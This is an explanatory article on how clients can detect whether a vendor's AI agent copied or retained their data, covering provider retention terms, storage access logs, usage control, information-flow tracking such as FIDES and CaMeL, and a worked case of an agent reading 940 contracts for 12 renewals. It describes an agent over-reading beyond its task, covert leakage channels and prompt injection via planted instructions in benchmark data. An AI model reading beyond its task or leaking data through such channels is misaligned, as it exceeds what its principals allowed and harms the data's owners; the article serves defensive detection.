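# Detecting data copied by delegated AI agents: access logs, canary tokens and data-loss prevention

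## What a delegated agent can copy, and who could notice

A delegated agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a client, such as sorting a mailbox, reconciling invoices or renewing contracts, using access the client has granted. It has to read the client's files, and reading a file always makes a copy of it, if only in memory for a few seconds. Detection means finding out whether any of those copies outlasted the task or reached a party the client did not choose. Clients can usually see that an agent opened their files, but they can seldom see what happened to the copies afterwards, because later copies sit on machines that other companies run.

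The tools for detecting this copying come from ordinary computer security, and most predate AI agents. An access log records who requested which item from a storage or application system, when and how. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data at chosen points, such as outgoing email, and warns about or blocks anything that breaks a rule about sensitive content. A honeytoken is a piece of data with no legitimate use, which a defender plants so that any use of it signals a problem. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* lists three classic forms: a user account, a file or a link that nobody has any reason to touch. A canary token is a honeytoken, such as a unique web address or a login key, that sends an alert when someone uses it. A canary document is a decoy document, or one that carries a canary token or a unique mark.

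In the 1980s Cliff Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, planted files about an invented defence project to keep an intruder connected long enough to trace him. Lance Spitzner's article *Honeytokens* (2003) later popularised the term "honeytoken" for this kind of planted data.

### Two thousand contracts, twelve renewals

A firm might have a folder of 2,000 supplier contracts, 12 of which are due for renewal. It hires a software vendor whose agent reads contracts, drafts new terms and sends them to suppliers. The firm gives the agent read access to the whole folder because picking out the right files is part of the agent's job. This is a vendor agent, meaning a delegated agent that runs on another company's machines, where the client cannot observe it.

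The agent could open 12 files or all 2,000. Over-reading means reading items that the delegated task did not require, which is hard to judge even in this simple case. The agent has to open many of the contracts to find the 12 if the expiry dates appear only inside them, but it doesn't need to open the other 1,988 if the firm has a spreadsheet of expiry dates.

Now follow one of the 12, a contract with a packaging supplier that lists unit prices.

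| Where the contract goes | What copy exists there | Whose records could show it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's storage system | The original | The firm's |
| The vendor's agent software | The downloaded file, its text, a transcript of the session, perhaps a search index | The vendor's |
| The vendor's monitoring tool | Recorded conversations that include the text | The vendor's and the toolmaker's |
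| A router or cloud reseller | The request in transit, and a stored record if recording is on | The router's or reseller's, and partly the vendor's |
| The model provider | The text in memory, then logs or stored files, depending on the terms | The provider's, and partly the vendor's |
| Outside tools the agent calls | Whatever the agent sent | The tool operator's, and perhaps the vendor's |
| Backups of any of these | Older versions of the same data | Those of whoever runs the system |

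The firm owns the records only in the first row. The agent signs in with credentials the firm issued and requests the file, then the storage system sends it and adds a line to the access log. In the other rows, the firm depends on what other companies record and are willing to show it.

The vendor's software converts the file to plain text and puts it, with instructions, into a prompt, the input to a language model. An agent that works over several days also needs a store of what it has done so far, which will often include pieces of the contract. Some vendors run this store themselves, while others rent a hosted agent service from the model provider, which then holds the store. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, session transcripts from its hosted product, Claude Managed Agents, persist until the customer deletes them. OpenAI applies the same rule to agent data, uploaded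 files and vector stores, which are search indexes made from documents. In both cases the customer is the vendor, so the firm that owns the contracts has no account with the provider and can't delete the data directly.

Vendors make further copies when they monitor their agents for errors. Grafana's Agent Observability product, for example, keeps conversations for 30 days by default and for up to a year by exception. If the vendor turns on automatic grading, the product also sends the messages to a second model that grades them, which may belong to another provider.

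The vendor may send requests to the model through a router, a service that chooses a model for each request. Ramp (2026), which sells spending-management software, launched one called Router in August. It sends each request to the cheapest model that meets a quality bar and switches automatically when a provider fails, so two requests about the same packaging contract can go to two different companies. Ramp keeps metadata for each request, including the model and provider, and the vendor may be able to see it through Ramp's dashboard.

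A cloud reseller might pass the data on to another company. The settings on AWS's Bedrock service range from no retention, where AWS neither writes requests to durable storage nor shares them with the model's maker, to one that permits such sharing.

The model provider then loads the text into memory, computes an answer and returns it. To make repeated prompts run faster, OpenAI may keep an encrypted intermediate form of a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it. Its background mode also stores responses on disk for roughly ten minutes. If the agent calls an outside service, such as one for electronic signatures, that service's policy covers whatever the agent sends. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude third parties from their retention terms.

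It is harder to tell how long data stays in backups. Companies routinely copy whole databases, and data deleted from the live system does not always disappear from older copies at once. Anthropic's page on API retention gives periods for transcripts, containers and flagged sessions but no separate one for backups.

Even the vendor has a limited view of this. The audit logs that OpenAI offers its API customers cover administrative events, such as changes to users and keys, but not the content of requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company logs every instance in which its reviewers open a retained conversation, and eligible organisations can add audit logs of such access. The vendor would receive those logs, and the firm would learn of an entry only if the vendor passed it on.

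### Four things "copied" can mean

A manager who asks whether the agent copied the packaging contract could have any of these in mind:

1. Brief processing. The text sits in memory or a short-lived cache while the model works. Every agent does this, whatever its maker has promised.
2. Retention the client agreed to. Retention is keeping a copy after the task that needed it has ended, and here the terms allow it.
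3. Retention the client did not agree to. The vendor promised to delete its search index when the renewals were done, for instance, and still has it.
4. Onward transfer, which is passing a copy to a party other than the one the client gave it to.

These overlap because the firm gave its contract to the vendor, so the vendor's routine request to a model provider is already an onward transfer. The firm quite possibly approved that transfer when it signed a list of subcontractors. A transfer to someone outside that list, such as a data broker or a rival of the packaging supplier, is more worrying, but the entry in the firm's access log looks the same in every case.

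### How much retention clients agree to

AI providers' data-retention terms change fast. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after answering. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable 5. The company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform and then delete them, unless its safety systems had flagged them or the law required longer. (Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the period as "at least 30 days".) Its reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt sent in the hope that one will work. In a risk report that Business Today quoted, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular.

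*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published by OpenAI on 19 August 2026, restated the company's promise not to retain eligible API customers' prompts or responses after processing. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies, which was fair for customers who qualify for zero retention. But OpenAI grants zero retention only on approval. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, so in August an OpenAI customer without that approval was in much the same position as a Fable 5 customer.

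Anthropic has since narrowed the contrast too. On 1 September, it announced a replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the replacement was ready. An early version followed in late November. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the 30 days still apply, but business customers may now hold the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data there. When a scan finds something, the customer gets the details, and Anthropic gets an alert but no access to the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports Anthropic's assurance that neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data has moved to the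 customer's storage.

Who can inspect the 30-day copy depends on who "the customer" is. If the firm with the contracts runs the agent on its own Anthropic account, the copy can now sit in the firm's own cloud, where the firm can inspect it. If the firm hired a vendor, the vendor is the customer, and the copy has moved from Anthropic to the vendor. Cognition, which sells autonomous software engineers, said in Anthropic's announcement that under the new system "customer data and identities never leave our side". This improves privacy from Anthropic but doesn't help a client find out what Cognition holds.

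Routers can keep data for much longer. Ramp's Router records content by default, and Ramp keeps model inputs, outputs and tool calls for one year. Tool calls are the agent's requests to other software, and they can contain whole passages of a contract. Cadena 3's *Ramp lanza Router, un servicio de enrutamiento de modelos de IA* (2026) reported that Ramp says it removes identifying information before using the records to improve the product. A customer can switch recording off, but this only stops future capture. If a vendor ran the renewals in September under the default setting and turned recording off in October, Ramp would still have the packaging contract in its archive the following summer. OpenRouter, a competing service, stores nothing unless the customer opts in or the content looks like child sexual abuse material.

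By installing one app, a client can accept several of these policies, disclosed in a single line of the app's listing. In one app's entry on Slack's site, the vendor states that it uses OpenAI and Anthropic with their default retention policies, which it describes as up to 30 days at each.

### Where the agreement runs out

Data can be kept without the client's agreement even when no one acts in bad faith. Suppose the vendor promises its clients zero retention and has arranged it with Anthropic. If its developers put the text of the packaging contract into an ordinary request to a qualifying model, Anthropic stores neither the prompt nor the answer. If they upload the contract through Anthropic's Files API, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date set by the vendor. If they use the code-execution feature, data in the container can stay for up to 30 days. Anthropic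 lets zero-retention customers use these features but treats doing so as a choice to step outside the arrangement. A developer at the vendor may make that choice without noticing, and the client firm knows nothing about it.

The promises also have exceptions. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep its inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under zero retention. It keeps the results of its safety classifiers whether or not a session is flagged. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, with written notice that again goes to the vendor. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) advises buyers to ask separately about prompts, responses, logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals, and to ask who holds the encryption keys. That is sensible advice,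 but buyers must still rely on the word of the company they are asking. A client cannot inspect a provider's disks, though a 2026 field test checked some providers' retention promises from the outside by planting secrets in prompts.

For the packaging contract and the 1,988 others that the agent had no need to renew, the firm needs evidence of what the agent read, what anyone kept, and where the data went. The firm's own records bear directly on what the agent read. For the rest, it needs either someone else's records or a signal triggered when somebody uses a copy.

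## Why a permitted read cannot be separated from a copy in theory

Reading a file means receiving its bits, so permission to read gives the receiver everything that copying requires. Once the firm's storage system has sent the packaging contract to the vendor's agent, the contract's bits are in the memory of the vendor's machine. The vendor's software can then discard them, save them or send them elsewhere without using the firm's storage system again.

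Computer scientists have known about this problem for more than fifty years. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on confidential data. Even if the service touches only the files the customer gave it, it can do its job badly or leak the data to the program's owner. Bad work leaves wrong outputs, which the customer can use to support a claim for compensation. After a leak, Lampson wrote, "there will generally be no indication" that anyone has compromised the data. Somebody will probably notice if the vendor's agent puts the wrong price into a renewal, but the draft will look the same whether or not the vendor has kept a copy of the price list.

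### The confinement problem

Lampson's confinement problem is how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. He began by listing ways the program could leak data to its owner. It could remember the data until the owner next called it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It could also hide data in the bill for its use, because the owner gets a copy, and even a bill with a strictly limited format could carry a few bits or tens of bits. Or it could vary its ratio of computing to disk use, so that another program could read a signal from the machine's changing performance. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for transferring information.

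Lampson then proposed rules that would close these routes. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The customer must be able to determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. The supervisor, now called the operating system, enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. Lampson thought all of this might be feasible, though it might take a lot of computing resources, so the theory doesn't rule out confinement, but it does require a supervisor that the customer can trust.

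A vendor agent breaks most of these rules in its normal operation. It keeps a memory of its work, and it calls a model provider and other services that the firm has not confined. The supervisor also belongs to the vendor. A dishonest vendor could save the whole contract to its own disk, so it would not need to hide prices in a bill.

### What access control decides, and what usage control adds

Ordinary access control determines who may open which item, and in what mode, such as read or write. The standard model is a matrix of users and items. In the firm's matrix, one cell would give the vendor's agent the right to read the contract folder. The storage system allows or refuses a request before it sends any data. As Park and Sandhu point out in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), access then usually continues without further checks.

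Their own model, UCON (usage control), lets checks continue during use. It adds obligations, which are things the user must do, and conditions, which are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. It can also update its records as a result of use, so a permission to use something five times a day runs out after the fifth use.

The firm could apply some of this on its own server. For example, it could let the agent read contracts only while the renewals are open, checking before each request that they still are. Revoking access after the seventh contract would stop the agent from reading the eighth, but the vendor would still have the first seven. To control those, UCON needs a trusted computing base and a reference monitor on the receiving side. This means the vendor's machine would need hardware and software that the vendor couldn't tamper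 with, including a component that checked every use of the files. Copy protection for e-books works this way, with the publisher's software on the reader's device controlling whether the book opens. *Mechanisms for Usage Control*, by Pretschner, Hilty and colleagues, also puts enforcement on the side of whoever receives the data.

Without that software, the firm has only the vendor's promise. In *On Obligations*, Hilty, Basin and Pretschner classified such promises by whether the party granting access can observe that they are kept. That party can observe only its own actions and the messages it sends or receives. It can tell whether a fee is paid within 30 days, but not whether data is deleted within a set time or distributed further. They propose replacing unobservable promises with observable ones, with the help of audits or legal means, and penalising violations. The firm might therefore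 require a deletion notice by a fixed date, but a vendor can send one without deleting anything.

### What a log entry does to the odds

Probability gives a more exact version of the argument. Suppose that before looking at any log, the firm thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the vendor will keep the packaging contract after the renewals, against its promise. (I.e. odds of 30 to 70. The figure is invented, but any other would do.) The log then shows that the agent opened the contract. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

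odds after the entry = odds before the entry × P(entry | copy kept) / P(entry | no copy kept)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the entry if the vendor keeps a copy divided by its probability if the vendor doesn't. The agent has to open the contract to renew it whether or not the vendor keeps a copy. Both probabilities are therefore close to 1, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at about 30 to 70.

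The same result holds in a group of 100 vendors where 30 keep a copy and 70 delete it. All 100 leave the same log entry, so selecting the vendors with an entry selects everyone, and the share that kept a copy is still 30%. Entries for the other 11 renewals don't help either, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.

This only works for log entries that are equally likely from keepers and other vendors, and some patterns are not. Suppose the firm gave the agent a spreadsheet of expiry dates, and the agent opened all 2,000 contracts anyway. If 20 of the 30 keepers would do that, but only 14 of the 70 others, then 20 of the 34 vendors showing this pattern are keepers, and the firm's estimate that it hired a keeper should rise from 30 to about 59 percent. The firm would have learned something about what sort of vendor it hired, but it still wouldn't have seen a copy, and an honest but badly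 designed agent might over-read in the same way.

Log evidence is much stronger for files that the agent never opened. If the log is complete and has no entry for a contract, the vendor cannot have copied that contract through this access. A firm that gives the agent only the 12 contracts it needs can therefore rule out such copying for the other 1,988, but not for those 12.

### Tracking data inside an agent the client runs

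The argument assumes that the firm sees nothing after the read. This fails if the firm runs the agent itself, because it can then build tracking into the agent. In one such technique, information-flow control, software labels data, carries the labels over to anything derived from that data, and checks them before the agent acts.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built by Microsoft researchers. One of its labels lists who may read an item. Suppose the packaging contract carries the label {firm, packaging supplier} and a freight contract carries {firm, haulier}. If the agent uses both contracts to write a draft, the draft's label lists only the readers they share, {firm}. FIDES then blocks the agent from emailing the draft to the packaging supplier, because the draft might contain the haulier's rates.

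An agent that read all 2,000 contracts this way would soon be unable to write to any supplier. To avoid this, FIDES can put a contract's text in a variable, so that the model planning the work receives only the variable's name. A second model, which has no access to tools, can read the text and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether the contract expires this year. The planning model could then find the 12 renewals without receiving the text of the other 1,988.

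Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, divides the work similarly. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model writes a plan as a short program, and another, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it, and applies the policy at each tool call. CaMeLoT, their extension, also checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can reject some forbidden steps before the agent opens a file.

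These records can change how likely a transfer seems. Suppose the firm initially estimates a 30 percent chance that its own agent passed the packaging contract to an outsider, and the tracking record shows no outgoing call that carried it. If the record is always clean when there was no transfer, but clean in only 5 percent of cases when there was one, the estimate falls to about 2 percent.

How low the 5 percent is depends on what the tracking misses. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that the agent won't send confidential data directly. For example, if the agent asks for a new quote whenever the current unit price is above some threshold, a supplier who gets the request learns something about the price, even though the email contains no figure. Blocking such indirect flows would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read something confidential. The guarantee doesn't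 cover timing signals either, so Lampson's covert channels remain open. According to *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026), data can also spread through paraphrase and through memory that lasts between sessions. Cai and Wen's tracker, NeuroTaint, detected flows from source to destination substantially better than FIDES did, though on a benchmark they built themselves.

FIDES also trusts the model and the agent's configuration, and by default it doesn't check requests to the model. If the firm runs FIDES with a model hosted by a provider, the contract can go to the provider and stay in its logs for 30 days without breaking a rule. Costa and colleagues note that the checks can be moved earlier where this matters.

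The FIDES tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data. The paper reports that 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o without policy checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. When nobody was attacking, FIDES completed 59 percent of the office tasks and 48 percent of the Slack tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 75 and 93 percent. A better model closed part of this gap. These are good results against outsiders who plant instructions, but the tests did not include a dishonest operator of the agent.

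In practice, the firm also has to label its data correctly. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) warns that FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer connects the contract folder without labelling it, the tracking will let the agent send contracts to anyone.

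With a vendor agent, all of this software belongs to the vendor. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL works even when the model is a black box, but the software around the model still has to enforce the policy. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, labels can travel as metadata with the data a tool returns, in a format that also works with agents that don't understand them. The firm could label all 2,000 contracts, but a vendor agent that ignored the labels would still receive the same text. The vendor could say that it respects the labels, or show the firm a tracking record, but the firm would have to trust the vendor in either case.

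### Hardware that proves which code handled the data

Attested hardware is meant to provide that trust remotely. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It computes a fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it with a key built into the chip. The firm checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has already examined. If they match, it sends an encrypted contract that only the program in the protected area can decrypt. Park and Sandhu had something like this in mind for UCON and pointed to two industry projects of the time, Microsoft's Palladium and the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance.

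This could give the firm evidence about whether the vendor kept a copy. If the attested program had no way to store or send the contract except in its reply to the firm, the firm could largely rule out a lasting copy. The firm would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the chip would have to withstand attacks by a vendor who physically holds it.

The program is a harder problem for a vendor agent, because a fingerprint identifies the code but doesn't make it safe. If the code sends transcripts to a monitoring service, as many vendors' software does, that service will still have the contract, even though the hardware can prove that this code ran. Lampson's rule about calling other programs also applies, so the router, the model provider and any outside tool would each need to run on attested hardware or have the firm's trust.

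The firm would also need to examine the vendor's code, and examine it again after each update, because every change produces a new fingerprint. Few vendors are likely to show a customer their whole product. Lampson noted that a service may be proprietary and need protection from its customer. An independent auditor could examine the code and publish the approved fingerprints. This would protect the vendor's secrets, but the firm would have to trust the auditor.

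## What access logs record when an agent reads data

A firm can read its own access logs without the vendor's help, so an investigation would normally start there. The amount of detail in each entry depends on the product. Storage services divide reads into different kinds of event, and Amazon's service doesn't record any reads until an administrator turns on logging for them.

### Viewing, downloading and reading through an API

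Agents usually read files through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data from another. After the renewals, a manager would ideally find separate log entries for employees who viewed a contract on screen, employees who saved it, and the agent that read it.

Google Drive comes closest to this. According to Google's *Drive log events*, opening a file produces a View event and saving it produces a Download event. When an app reads the file through a Google API, Drive instead records an "Item content accessed" event, which can include the app's name, its ID and the API method it used. If the contracts are in Drive, the firm can filter the log for the agent's app to list what it read. The page also mentions API methods for Download events, so it makes sense to search for both. Administrators couldn't see downloads that apps triggered through the APIs until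 May 2024, according to Google's *Introducing audit logs for these API-based actions* (2024).

Drive's entries for people are less clear. Drive logs a PDF preview as a Download, so an employee who glances at a signed PDF contract leaves the same entry as one who saves it to a laptop. Drive may also fetch nearby files in case the employee wants them next, which it logs as prefetching. Some copies never appear as Downloads, including files in a browser's offline cache and Drive files that someone sends as Gmail attachments.

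For files that Microsoft 365 keeps in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's *Audit log activities* lists FilePreviewed, FileAccessed and FileDownloaded, plus FileSyncDownloadedFull for files that the OneDrive sync app copies to a computer. The list has no separate event for reads through an API. An app with its own permission to read a site often leaves a FileAccessed entry, as does a person who opens a document.

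Some of these entries can appear even when no one opened the file. Microsoft warns that a browser can fetch a file in advance and so produce a FilePreviewed event for something that never appeared on the user's screen. In *What level of M365/EntraID/Azure auditing is needed to unequivocally determine user activity*, Goodwin (2024) describes a company that found many FileAccessed and FilePreviewed entries for an employee who should not have had access to the files. After investigating further, the company concluded that the employee had never opened them and that the browser had produced the entries while loading pages. This is one administrator's account on a help forum, but it fits Microsoft's warning.

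An agent that calls an API directly doesn't have this problem, because no browser is preloading data it might request next. Some agents operate a browser by clicking through pages, and their log entries would look like a person's in either system.

Viewing a file in Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, makes the same GetObject request as downloading it, whatever tool is used. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, classes these requests as data events. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default and charges extra for them. An administrator has to turn on this logging and choose which storage it covers. If the firm does this only after the renewals, it will have no record of the files read during them.

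Even when CloudTrail is recording data events, they don't appear on its Event history page, as AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event history* explains. The firm has to query the log files instead. A manager who checked only Event history would find no reads and might wrongly conclude that the agent had opened nothing.

AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail data event log file examples for S3 Tables* covers a related kind of storage, but a sample entry in it shows roughly what the firm would get. The sample contains the user's name and access key, the time, the network address, the file's name and the software that made the request (here, AWS's command-line tool). If an entry also gives the number of bytes sent, the firm can check whether the agent fetched all or only part of the contract. But the entry is the same whether or not the vendor keeps the file.

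A log entry showing that an agent queried a database table reveals little about whether it read more than it needed. If the firm kept its contract terms as 2,000 rows in a table, one query could return a single row or all 2,000. CloudTrail can log requests for individual items in DynamoDB, one of AWS's databases, and requests that reach AWS's RDS databases through the RDS Data API. These are also data events, so they are off by default.

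To measure over-reading in a database, the firm would want the text of each query and the number of rows returned, and it should check in advance whether its database product logs either. With the text, it could rerun the query on a backup from the same day and see which contracts come back. A row count alone would show that 940 rows were returned but not which ones. An employee's reporting tool and an agent can send exactly the same query, so the account name is the main way to tell them apart.

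### Whose name is on the entry

The name in the log depends on how the firm set up the agent's access. S3 logs record the owner of the access key, so if a developer gave the agent an employee's key, the log would attribute all of the agent's reads to that employee.

In SharePoint, an application with its own organisation-wide permission appears under the name app@sharepoint. Microsoft's own background processes also use this name, for example when they apply retention policies to files. A count of everything under app@sharepoint could therefore mix the vendor's reads with Microsoft's background activity. Microsoft suggests checking the application's display name field, which might help to separate them.

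Google's log can identify both the user and the app. It also has a field that marks impersonation, meaning that an app used a company-wide permission to act on a user's behalf. If the vendor signs in with its own Google account, the firm gets less information. The log names an outside account only if someone has explicitly shared the file with that account, and otherwise lists the account as anonymous. It records no network address for outside users.

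If someone outside the firm copies a Drive file to an external location, the firm's log records a "Source Copy" event marked as external. This event covers only Drive's own copy function, so if an agent reads the packaging contract through the API and saves the text on the vendor's server, the log shows just "Item content accessed".

Microsoft's records for Copilot, its AI assistant, are much more detailed. Each record lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed to answer a prompt. According to Microsoft, the record also gives the action (such as "read"), any sensitivity label on the file, and the ID and name of the agent involved. An investigator can therefore connect a file to the exchange in which Copilot opened it. In 2025 outsiders reported a gap in Copilot's audit records, which Microsoft then fixed.

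These records come automatically with Microsoft's own AI products. For other companies' AI applications, the firm has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing, and Microsoft charges per record. A firm that hired an outside vendor may therefore pay extra and still get less detail, because the vendor's software could also read files through the ordinary API, which would leave only the ordinary file events.

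Krebs on Security (2024) reported a similar problem with defaults on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Attackers used stolen credentials to run models at the account owners' expense, and AWS's logs left out prompts and outputs by default. None of the customers that the security company Permiso investigated had turned on full logging, so they couldn't see what the attackers were doing with the models. If the firm ran its own contract agent on Bedrock, it would need full logging to find out which contract text went into the model.

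### How long the entries last

Google keeps Drive's log for six months, and Google's *Data retention and lag times* states that administrators can't change this. Administrators can also store the logs in Google Cloud, Google's hosting business. Microsoft keeps its logs for 180 days by default. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) puts the maximum at 365 days for customers with an E5 licence, one of Microsoft's more expensive plans. S3's log entries are files in the firm's own storage, and AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* advises customers to set a rule that deletes the files after the period they expect to need them.

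A copy can outlast these records. If the agent sent the packaging contract through Ramp's Router in September, with the default one-year storage on, Drive's record of the read would be gone by the end of March, but Ramp would still have the text. To be able to investigate later, a firm should export its logs as soon as the renewals are finished.

| System | A person views | A person downloads | An agent reads through an API | Identity in the entry | How long it lasts |
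|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, with data events on | GetObject | GetObject | GetObject, the same as a person | User name, access key, network address, software | Until the firm deletes it |
| Microsoft 365 files | FilePreviewed or FileAccessed | FileDownloaded, or FileSyncDownloadedFull for synced files | Often FileAccessed, which looks like a view | The user, or app@sharepoint | 180 days, or up to 365 with E5 |
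| Microsoft 365 mail | MailItemsAccessed, "bind" type | MailItemsAccessed, "sync" type | MailItemsAccessed, normally "bind", which looks like a view | The user, network address, mail software, session | 180 days, or up to 365 with E5 |
| Google Drive | View, or Download for a PDF preview | Download | Item content accessed | The user, plus the app's name and ID | Six months |
| Amazon DynamoDB, with data events on | A request for items | The same | The same | The account that made the request | Until the firm deletes it |

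### Why investigators presume that synchronised mail was copied

Microsoft states plainly what the two types of mail event in the table, bind and sync, can't show. It wrote its instructions for investigators who need to know which messages an intruder saw after taking over an email account in their organisation.

A bind is access to an individual message. Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, records the message's ID and groups all binds within two minutes into one record. It also drops repeat binds within an hour unless a detail such as the network address differs. Investigators can use the IDs to list the messages and check each one for sensitive content.

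A sync happens when the desktop version of Outlook downloads mail to a computer, typically in large batches. Exchange writes one record for the whole folder, because one record per message would produce a huge log. Investigators should therefore assume every message in the folder is compromised. If the sync came from the same network address and mail protocol as the intruder's other activity, Microsoft tells them to assume the intruder has the entire mailbox.

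The log doesn't list the messages, which is part of the problem, but a longer log still wouldn't show which ones the intruder read. Once Outlook has downloaded the mail, the intruder can disconnect the computer from the internet and read it there, and Exchange can't record that. NVISO's *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025) notes that the intruder may still have the downloaded messages after access is cut off.

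Investigators can't tell reading from copying in the log, so the rule treats reading as copying. This is deliberately pessimistic, because an intruder who synced a folder of 5,000 messages may have looked at only three. But the organisation may have legal duties that depend on what it can rule out. Microsoft gives the example of US health privacy law, under which organisations have to report a breach of patient data unless they can prove that none occurred. For them, missing an exposed message can be much more expensive than treating a safe one as exposed.

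A firm can apply this rule to its vendor with two changes. First, the presumption should cover everything the agent read, including messages that appear in the log only as binds. Microsoft says that only desktop Outlook produces sync records, so an agent that fetches mail through an API should produce binds. (*Audit log activities* describes sync more broadly and includes mail protocols such as IMAP.) An agent could fetch and save all 5,000 messages one at a time and leave only binds. A bind is no evidence that the vendor didn't keep the message, even though it looks like more limited access because it names a single message.

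It is sensible for the firm to treat a contract as copied when deciding which files to name in a deletion request or which suppliers to warn after a breach at the vendor. That assumption doesn't justify accusing the vendor, because the firm made it without evidence of a copy.

### The mail log that exposed an intrusion in 2023

Access logs sometimes reveal intrusions. In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into US government mail. Office 365 for IT Pros (2023) recounts that administrators at a federal civilian agency raised the alarm after noticing unusual activity in their MailItemsAccessed events, a sign that someone or something other than the owners was reading the mailboxes.

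Many other customers had no such events because MailItemsAccessed was then part of Microsoft's premium audit service, which came with E5 licences and certain add-ons. Customers on the cheaper E3 licence had only the standard service. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, strongly encouraged organisations to turn on the premium logging and noted that it required the higher licence. It also cites a federal rule requiring agencies to keep Microsoft audit logs for at least 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage, compared with Microsoft's standard 180 days.

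Microsoft later made MailItemsAccessed available to more customers. E3 customers had to wait until the summer of 2024, according to an update on Office 365 for IT Pros, but the event is now part of the standard service and on by default for E3 and E5 users. In January 2025 CISA published the *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook*, to which several Microsoft teams contributed.

The log revealed the intrusion in this case because the intruders had no right to read the mail. An unexplained read was enough to raise the alarm, and the agency didn't have to show that anyone had kept a copy. A vendor agent reads with permission, so the firm expects to find the same kind of entry. To find suspicious reads, the firm has to look for those that the agent was allowed to make but didn't need for its task.

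### 940 contracts for 12 renewals

Suppose the firm keeps its contracts in Google Drive. The vendor's agent has the spreadsheet of expiry dates and connects as an app with its own ID. When the agent finishes the work, the firm filters the log for that ID and exports the result.

The export has 1,310 lines, but some are repeated reads of the same contract, so the firm counts distinct document IDs and gets 940. These include all 12 renewals, so the agent read 928 contracts that the task didn't require. The 940 contracts are 47 percent of the folder.

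The log entries prove over-reading. They come from API reads, which Drive logs separately from prefetching, so the firm doesn't have to worry that a browser produced them. The firm can also largely rule out copying of the 1,060 contracts with no entry, though Google warns that in rare cases Drive might not report events.

The agent may have read the 928 contracts for a harmless reason. For example, it might have been looking for the firm's usual wording on price increases, searched the folder for "price adjustment" and opened every result. The firm can check this because Drive logs searches made through its public APIs, including the query and information about the results. If the results match the 928 contracts, the search explains why the agent read them. The vendor should still fix its agent, since three or four examples of the wording would have been enough.

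Or the vendor's software might have been building a search index, reading the folder in advance so that the agent could find things quickly. The log would probably show a steady run of reads through the folder before the agent drafted anything. The indexing might have stopped at 940 files because of an error or a file limit.

Indexing is an innocent reason to read the contracts, but a search index often contains passages of the original text, and this one would be on the vendor's machines. If the vendor replies that only its indexer read the contracts, it is in effect saying that it stored material from up to 940 of them. The firm should then ask when the vendor will delete the index and whether the index has backups.

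Even if the search explanation is right, the log doesn't show whether the contracts were kept. The agent might have discarded each one after a second, or all 928 might still be in a session transcript that nobody has deleted. Over-reading may make it somewhat more likely that the vendor keeps data, but a vendor could also read only the 12 contracts it needed and save them all without the log showing anything wrong.

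### Signals that narrow the question

The firm can get more out of the 940 entries by comparing them with what it would expect.

The number of reads is the easiest thing to compare with earlier rounds of renewals. If the last three rounds involved between 20 and 50 reads each, a round with 940 needs explaining, though if every round involved about 900, the agent is probably just badly designed. The firm can also have Google alert it to events in the Drive log, which would let it ask questions while the agent is still working. Some firms also add decoy files that raise an alarm when opened.

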